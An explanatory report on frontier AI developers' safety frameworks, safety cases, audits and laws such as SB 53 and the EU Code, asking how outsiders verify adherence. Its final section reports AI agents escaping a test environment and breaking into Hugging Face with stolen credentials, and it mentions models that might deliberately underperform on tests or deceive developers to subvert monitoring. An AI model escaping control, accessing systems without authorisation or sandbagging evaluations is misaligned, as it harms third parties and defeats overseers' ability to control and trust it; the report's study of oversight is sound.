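# AI developers' safety guidelines and safety cases, and how adherence is verified

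## What are safety guidelines, safety frameworks and safety cases?

Safety guidelines, safety frameworks and safety cases are documents about the severe risks of the most capable AI models. Governments and industry bodies write guidelines for frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. The developers write frameworks to set out their own plans, and safety cases to argue that a particular system is safe enough to use.

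"Severe" has a fairly definite meaning here. California's *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers three routes to such harm: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that a model carries out with no meaningful human supervision; and a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

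Adherence is hard to verify mostly because developers write their own frameworks, run many of the tests themselves and largely decide what to publish. Outsiders who want to know whether a company kept its commitments often have to rely on the company's own account.

### The documents

Five kinds of document recur, with different authors and readers.

| Document | Who writes it | When | For whom |
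|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guideline | An industry body, a standards body or a government | Ahead of practice, with later revisions | Developers |
| Safety framework | A developer, for the whole company | Before the decisions it governs, with regular updates | The public, regulators, the company's own staff |
| System card | A developer, for one model | At release | Users, researchers, regulators |
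| Risk report | A developer, for its models taken together | Every few months | The board, staff and, with parts withheld, the public |
| Safety case | A developer, for one system in one setting | Before a major decision, such as a release | A reviewer, then whoever makes the decision |

A safety guideline is a published rule or recommendation on how developers should manage risk. Guidelines apply across companies, and many are not binding unless a company agrees to follow them or a legislature makes them law.

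A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes which severe risks it tests for, the thresholds it sets, and what it will do when a model reaches them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes a typical threshold in its comparison of frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI treats a model as "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to withhold such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

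A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to lower a risk. Examples include blocking certain requests and restricting access to the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Some developers also sort models into risk tiers, which are graded levels of capability or risk within one category. Microsoft, for example, rates a model low, medium, high or critical for its usefulness in building weapons of mass destruction.

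A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, results and safeguards. A risk report is broader and comes out on a regular schedule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and any internal ones it judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The report must assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company publishes a redacted version and shares the full report with at least 200 employees.

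A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given setting. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) emphasizes the importance of the argument. A developer could publish test results in a system card and leave readers to judge whether they are reassuring. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the results are enough, and the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. The developer also has to define "safe enough". One illustration in the paper sets the threshold at less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

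Nobody has met that standard for a frontier system by argument alone, and for now developers can produce only partial safety cases. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute concede in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that the field does not yet know how to write robust arguments of this kind, and so cannot write full and correct safety cases.

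### From pledges to law

These documents are recent. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised security testing, protection of model weights, a way of marking AI-generated audio and images, and public reports on what their systems could and could not do, according to the law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September. The White House called the pledges a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

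Anthropic's (2023) first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week after that second announcement. It was the first framework of its kind from any company, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. A week after the policy took effect, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed more generally that a developer should state what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improved. METR hoped that companies would learn by doing and that regulators could later borrow what worked, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

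In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework before the next summit in France. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) goes much further than the 2023 pledges. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to proceed only if residual risk would stay below them, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model at all. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a published framework, so at least eight signatories were missing from its list.

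California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, making California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The legislators' stated reason was that, although frameworks had already become an industry best practice, not every developer reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Signatories to the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act are asked to define measurable risk tiers.

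Two more American states have since passed laws. Illinois's governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that adds yearly audits (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, 2026) and starts in 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general has already set up a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

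### Adequacy, adherence and safety

A law can require a company to follow its safety framework without ensuring that the framework is adequate. A hypothetical example helps to distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse.

Suppose a company promises to test every new model with 100 questions about making a known pathogen, and to put a filter on any model that scores above 80. Its next model scores 60, so the company releases it without a filter. But the test covers only textbook knowledge. Most beginners fail because their laboratory work goes wrong, and this model is excellent at diagnosing failed experiments. The company followed its rule, but the system is still dangerous because the rule was a poor one.

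Now suppose the company builds a small model for summarising emails and somebody forgets to give it the exam. The company has broken its promise, but no harm results because the model could not help anyone make anything dangerous. Finally, suppose the company rewrites the exam to cover laboratory work properly, then skips it for a powerful model because the launch date is close. The improved rule does not make the public any safer, because the company did not follow it.

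A framework or commitment is adequate if following it would keep risk acceptably low. A developer adheres to it by doing what it requires. Safety is a property of the system itself. Full adherence to an adequate framework or commitment supports the claim that a system is safe, though some risk remains. It supports that claim only as far as the judgement of adequacy is right, and people have to make that judgement in advance, about models that may not exist yet.

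People who work on these documents distinguish between whether a framework is adequate and whether the developer adheres to it. The Seoul signatories agreed to explain how outsiders take part in assessing the adequacy of their frameworks and, as a separate item, their adherence to them. Buhl and colleagues argue that a developer that shows only that it followed its framework has not yet made a safety case, because it must also explain why following the framework avoids unacceptable risk. Anthropic commissions a roughly annual outside review of its main procedural commitments, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", according to its policy. A clean result from that review would be evidence that Anthropic followed its procedures, but not that its models are safe.

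In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which it had not followed the letter of its own safety policy. One round of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. That may well be right, but Anthropic was assessing its own lapses.

### Testing a model and checking a company

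An evaluation here means a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as the exam in the example. (Some authors also use the word for examining a company.) An outside laboratory could give the released model the same exam and confirm the score of 60. It would still not know whether the company ran the exam before the release, what the company would have done with a score of 85, or whether the company is already using a stronger model internally.

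In a compliance review, an outside party checks whether a developer adhered to its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to control the risk. A compliance reviewer might read internal reports, interview staff and inspect monitoring systems, none of which requires querying the model.

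An audit is an outside party's check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public evidence. The criteria can include the developer's own framework, so "audit" overlaps with "review". Homewood and colleagues reserve "review" for checks against standards that a company has set itself, and note that audits tend to be more formal, to deal with legal obligations and to give more confidence. The confidence an audit gives depends on what evidence the auditors could see and how thoroughly they examined it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes grading audits by assurance level, from a first level at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to a fourth at which they could rule out serious deception. The paper places the industry's best practice in January 2026 at the first level.

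Brundage and colleagues also explain that even excellent model tests cannot replace an audit, because risk comes from the models together with the surrounding software, the computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. A model that no customer uses can still do harm if someone steals it, or if the company relies on it internally without proper checks.

### Why outsiders cannot simply look

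A sceptic can buy a car and take it apart, but a frontier developer's customers can usually only send requests to a model and read its answers. The company keeps the weights, the test logs and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release to itself. Brundage and colleagues point out that what it publishes rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether anyone softened or left out an unwelcome result. They expect this gap in outsiders' knowledge to widen, partly because developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, and partly because more capable models may deliberately underperform in tests.

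The gap also exists within the companies. Homewood and colleagues observe that the people who carry out a framework know things that senior managers, the board and most other employees do not. A director who votes to approve a release may be relying on the same summary as everyone else.

Some of the secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model might help build a weapon would help someone build one, and a full description of a filter helps people get around it. California's law lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

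Outside experts can see more if a developer gives them access. Brundage and colleagues report that this access usually depends on one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it others can read.

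## What do the published guidelines require?

An outsider can check whether a developer followed a rule only if it is clear what would break the rule. If a company promises to evaluate every model before release, the dates in its test logs will show whether it did. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is harder to check, because the company can defend almost anything it did as appropriate. The published guidelines contain many promises of both kinds, often in the same paragraph.

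### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 made eight numbered promises. The wording, in the copy kept by the policy archive AGORA, is much stricter in some places than in others. Signatories promise to assess a frontier model's risks before they deploy it, but to do so before and during training only "as appropriate". Someone with access to a company's records could establish that it skipped the assessment before deployment, but would find it much harder to show that it should have run one during training.

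Each company must also explain how it chose its thresholds for intolerable risk, give specific examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close its models are to them. According to a closing note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. These requirements are fairly demanding for a voluntary text, but the companies pick the thresholds themselves, and may define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or where the model will be used. Each signatory also decides which risks count as severe, because the text does not list any. It does not mention even biological weapons or cyberattacks, which dominate most companies' frameworks.

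The duty not to develop or deploy a model whose residual risk would exceed those thresholds is only as testable as the thresholds themselves. If a threshold is a score on a known test, an outsider who sees the model's score can tell whether the company should have stopped, but a threshold such as "a significant increase in risk" leaves that judgment to the company.

Some of the other promises are too loose to check. Signatories promise to keep investing in their ability to manage risk and to give "sufficient resources" to the people responsible. They also promise to publish how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share any details they withhold from the public with trusted parties, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

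Companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in their assessments. This promise is easy to check but also easy to keep, because a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

### How the companies filled in the blanks

The Seoul text let each company decide the substance of its own framework, so the frameworks show how the signatories interpreted it. METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Some, including Anthropic's, have changed since, but the comparison is still a useful guide to which elements are common or rare.

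All twelve frameworks include some safeguards for deployed models, an arrangement for accountability and a procedure for updating the document. Every framework except that of the South Korean company Naver covers the security of model weights. Fewer include the parts that would constrain a company most. Nine have capability thresholds, nine state when or how often the company will run evaluations, and only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capability when testing it. Leaving out that last commitment could matter a great deal, because a company that tests a model with poor prompts and no tools will get a lower score than a determined user would, and may conclude in good faith that the model is below the threshold.

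Nine frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, but only six do both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. In METR's count, the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI have no conditions for halting development, although all four companies had accepted such a condition in Seoul. Cohere's framework has no conditions for halting deployment either. A weak clause counts the same as a strong one, so the real differences could be larger.

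The frameworks agree more on which risks to cover. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all cover cyberattacks. Half include AI that automates AI research, on the theory that such a model could speed up the development of more dangerous ones. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia list large-scale manipulation. Cohere is again the outlier, with a framework about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

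Companies that cover the same risk may set quite different thresholds. For biological weapons, G42's threshold concerns help to someone with only introductory biology experience. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR read referred to people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Microsoft rates a model "high" if it gives meaningful help to a medium-skilled person with a known weapon, or to an expert with a novel one.

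The companies also measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta asks to what extent a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival has already released a model that would help a bioterrorist just as much, then on the natural reading of Meta's wording, a new model enables nothing unique and may fall below the threshold. It would still count under OpenAI's wording, because the baseline is fixed at 2021.

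Meta's approach can reasonably be defended on the grounds that withholding a model achieves little if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the help available to attackers can increase without any single release crossing a threshold. An auditor who checked each company only against its own framework would find nothing wrong.

Some companies prefer numerical thresholds, while others rely on judgement. xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, rely heavily on benchmark scores, which are the easiest kind of threshold to check. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds, arguing that they are more flexible while the science is young. A numerical threshold is only as good as the test it is based on, and a company can weaken it with noncommittal wording. xAI's framework, for example, describes the thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company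 "may utilize".

### Advice from the industry

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has tried to make these practices more consistent. The series of technical reports it published in 2025 is more useful on method than the Seoul text.

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) covers how to choose risks and set thresholds. A developer could in theory set a threshold directly on risk, such as a yearly probability of mass deaths, but nobody has good data on how often such events would happen. A capability threshold is instead based on what the model can do, which testers can measure. The link from ability to harm is left to a written account of how an attack might unfold, and much of the uncertainty ends up there.

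*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) covers methods for testing models. Automated question sets are cheap and quick, so they suit a first pass. Experts can then probe the model by hand. In the most expensive kind of study, some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and the difference in their results is used to estimate how much the model helps. Testers may also need a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse requests, because a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker would find a way to use.

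*Frontier Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by where they act. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, monitor conversations and block suspicious ones, or restrict who gets access. The Forum favours using several of these safeguards together, because each sometimes fails.

Another report covers third-party assessments. None of the reports binds the members, and a company that ignored them all would break no promise. They are therefore more useful as criteria for judging frameworks than as rules for checking companies' compliance.

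### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed guideline is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

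The Code's ten commitments describe a cycle in which a signatory writes a framework, identifies a model's risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, adds safeguards and reports to the Commission's AI Office. Signatories must analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. A company that left manipulation out of its analysis because its own framework does not mention it would clearly breach the Code, but not the Seoul text.

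For each risk, the company defines tiers. According to the wording METR reproduces, these must be measurable, rest at least partly on model capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The last condition obliges the company to add a higher tier when a model reaches the highest existing one, because the framework would otherwise give no warning of anything worse.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case tests missed an ability or safeguards work less well than expected. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risk again. Because the rule covers use as well as release, it also applies to models that a company uses only internally.

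The Code contains no figure for acceptable risk, and each company decides whether its model's risk is acceptable. If two signatories had identical models and test results, one could release its model and the other could withhold it without either breaking the Code.

What the Code does demand is an explanation. Before or at release, the company gives the AI Office a model report. (It may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version.) The report must contain:

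- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders had any influence
- the results of the evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one.

The duty to justify makes the model report similar to a safety case. The second item is the most useful to a sceptic. For example, a company might write that its justification holds only while no outsider can reliably get past its filters. If someone then publishes a reliable method, the AI Office does not need to debate what "acceptable" means, because the company has already described when its argument fails. The random samples also help because they make it harder for a company to show only flattering transcripts.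 For its most capable models, a company must normally update the report at least every six months.

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or unless they looked early for suitable evaluators and could not find any. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A company that relies on the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. An outsider could check whether a call took place and how long it was open. It is harder to check whether the applicants were really unsuitable, or whether a new model is "similarly safe" to an older one, a judgment the company initially makes itself.

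At least once a year, a signatory must review whether its framework is adequate and whether it has adhered to it. The adherence review must record any instances in which the company did not follow the framework, and why. The company is still assessing itself, but if it wrote a false assessment, investigators could later compare that document with internal emails and test logs.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are the easiest part to test. A company must report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

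Other commitments are much less specific. Companies must take "appropriate" safety measures and promote a healthy risk culture. The security commitment requires a signatory to name the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, including insiders and criminal groups, so an auditor can at least check the defences against those attackers. This commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

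The public gets much less information than the AI Office. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their framework and model reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An ordinary researcher may therefore have no way to confirm that a signatory is following the Code fully.

### NIST and ISO

Two older standards apply to AI of all kinds, from CV-sorting software to chatbots, and frontier developers sometimes cite them.

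The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. It has four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation assigns responsibility, works out where a system could do harm, tests for it and then deals with the most important problems. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, but it advises organisations to cease development and deployment safely where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently. It sets no threshold for sufficient management. A later companion document on generative AI includes access to information about weapons of mass destruction in its list of risks.

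ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for AI management systems. To be certified, an organisation must have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, run internal audits and have senior managers review the results. It must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls listed in an annex. An accredited outside auditor can check all of this, so in one sense the standard is the most testable of the guidelines. But the certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a company could be certified and still set its threshold for bioweapons help far too high.

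### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a new voluntary agreement at the White House. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in Seoul, did not sign this agreement. It is called both the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

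The accord is one page long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Robust internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
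2. An internal team ensures that the controls are operating as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The words about hacking reflect the events of the summer, when AI agents broke into outside systems. The rest resembles how banks and listed companies organise internal control.

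"Operating as intended" is a narrow test. Suppose a company intends its filter to stop half of all requests for help with a nerve agent, and the filter stops half. The internal team and the external auditor can both truthfully report that it operates as intended. The company that set the target decides whether half is enough, and none of the four layers requires anyone else to consider that question. The accord therefore provides for checks on adherence but not on adequacy. It also sets no thresholds and imposes no duty to stop, although Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had accepted both in Seoul two years before.

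The accord goes further than Seoul on outside checks. Seoul asked companies to explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders in assessing risks, while the accord commits them to bringing in an independent auditor. That is a significant change for any company that previously relied on its own staff, although Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord also needs rules for the auditors.

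Nobody can enforce the accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. They also point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this a vague reference that leaves room for stricter federal rules later.

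The original text had no dates, which made it nearly impossible to break. On 3 December 2026 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed official deadlines for four central goals, according to the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House published the list that evening, and *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) sets it out. By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

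Most of these are easy to test, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. The board meeting is harder to test, because a company that fails to hold one can say that it aimed to. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies must hire them a month before the standards are due, so an auditor who starts promptly may spend January without an agreed minimum to measure the controls against. The hiring deadline also gives little indication of what the auditor will be allowed to see.

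### The guidelines compared

In the table, T marks a requirement that an outsider could test, though often only with access to the company's records. V marks one that is too vague to test because it depends on an undefined word or on the company's own judgement. The Forum's reports have no marks because they are advice.

| Guideline | Risks covered | Thresholds | Safeguards | Duty to stop | Outside checks | Publication |
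|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | "Severe" risks, chosen by the company (V) | Company sets and explains its own (T) | Enough to keep risk within thresholds (V) | No development or deployment if risk cannot stay below thresholds (T if they are measurable) | Explain outsiders' role, "if at all" (T) | A safety framework (T); progress on the commitments, with exceptions (V) |
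| Frontier Model Forum reports (2025) | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour | Advice on choosing them | Advice on combining layers | None | Advice in a separate report | None |
| EU Code, safety chapter (2025) | Four named risks (T); others the company identifies (V) | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached (T) | "Appropriate" measures (V); named types of attacker to keep out (T) | Proceed only if the company finds risk acceptable (V) | External evaluators (T), with two exceptions (partly V) | Report to the AI Office (T); public summary where necessary (V) |
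| NIST framework (2023) | Any risk from AI (V) | None; the organisation sets its tolerance | Treat risks by priority (V) | Cease if risk is unacceptable (V) | Independent assessors or uninvolved staff (T) | No public report |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Any risk from AI (V) | Organisation sets its own risk criteria (T) | Listed controls, with omissions justified (T) | None | Audit, for those seeking a certificate (T) | No public report |
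| White House accord (2026) | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking (T) | None | "Robust" controls (V); minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (T) | None | External auditor by 31 December 2026 (T) | Roadmap for controls by 31 December 2026 (T) |

The testable entries mostly concern whether something exists, such as a framework, a report or an auditor, and by what date. The vague ones tend to concern how low the risk must be and how good the safeguards must be, which presumably matter most to the public. They are vague partly because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of a frontier model well enough to write a number into an international agreement. A number chosen in 2024 might also have been badly wrong by 2026. Companies also have an interest in flexible wording, and it is hard to tell from a finished text which reason mattered more.

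A vague guideline can still lead to a testable rule if it makes the company write one. "Appropriate safeguards" means little by itself, but suppose a signatory to the EU Code writes in its framework that any model above a certain tier must have a filter that blocks at least 99% of a fixed set of weapons questions. An auditor can then run the questions, and if the filter blocks only 90%, the company has failed to adhere to its framework, however "appropriate" is interpreted. Once the company has committed to a figure, critics can also argue about whether 99% is adequate.

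The weakness of this method is that the company can change the figure. Under both the Seoul text and the EU Code, companies are expected to revise their frameworks, and forbidding revisions would be foolish while the science is moving so quickly. Under the Seoul text, a signatory that changes its approach must publish the change and the reasons for it. An outsider therefore needs the version that was in force on the day of the decision. Even then, a company that weakens its requirements a week before a launch may have complied fully with that version.

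## When does the law make a developer follow its own framework?

A company that breaks a purely voluntary framework risks little more than embarrassment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish or risk a civil penalty. The law leaves the content of the safety rules to the companies. New York and Illinois have adopted the same approach with some changes, and European Union law has a similar effect but works differently.

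### How SB 53 works

The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers. Outsiders can often look up a company's revenue, but usually only the developer knows how much computing went into a model. The state's Department of Technology must consider this problem when it recommends yearly updates to the definitions.

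SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law does not specify where a threshold should lie or how well a safeguard should work. It also does not require a company to hire outside assessors, only to describe its approach to using them.

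The words "comply with" turn the company's promises into legal duties. SB 53 therefore enforces adherence, and leaves adequacy largely to the developer.

A company has to review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The statute does not require advance notice, so a company could apparently relax a rule and release a model before publishing the change.

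By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all of this in a system card. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these internal-use summaries through a records request.

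SB 53 also bars frontier developers from materially misleading people about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and bars large developers from misleading people about whether they followed their frameworks. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The defence does not cover the duty to comply with the framework, so a company that sincerely but wrongly announced that it had done so might escape a penalty for the announcement and still owe one for the breach.

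Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its framework, makes a banned statement, misses an incident report or fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is trivial unless there are many violations. The penalty covers only large developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident, even though that developer also has a duty to report it.

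The Office of Emergency Services mostly has to rely on information that others send it. SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company's test logs and requires no outside audit, although the law protects employees who report violations.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its frontier AI law.

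The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It has four branches:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour.

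Nobody has reported an injury from the attack or damage close to a billion dollars, which rules out the first three. The fourth arguably applies, since the agents did get around OpenAI's controls. But this happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, and it is unclear whether a test of hacking ability counts as one designed to elicit deception of the developer. The state would also have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

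On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would clearly count. SB 53 already covers unreleased models to some extent, because catastrophic risk includes risk from development and a framework has to cover internal use, so the new definition of an incident is probably the more important change. OpenAI also gives up fairly little by asking for this, because it had already disclosed its own attack and the new duty would bind its rivals too, including Anthropic and Meta,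 which disclosed similar escapes within days.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under older laws. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that the nuisance statute covers interference with rights that a community shares.

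Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while for weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

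The suit shows that a state can sue over safety promises without a special AI law. A law against fraudulent business practices can cover misleading claims in blog posts and voluntary frameworks as well as in documents that SB 53 requires. But the state has more to prove under such a law, because it must show what the company told people and that this would mislead them, whereas under SB 53 it only has to show that a large developer did not do what its framework said. A violation of SB 53 could in principle also count as an "unlawful" practice under the older law.

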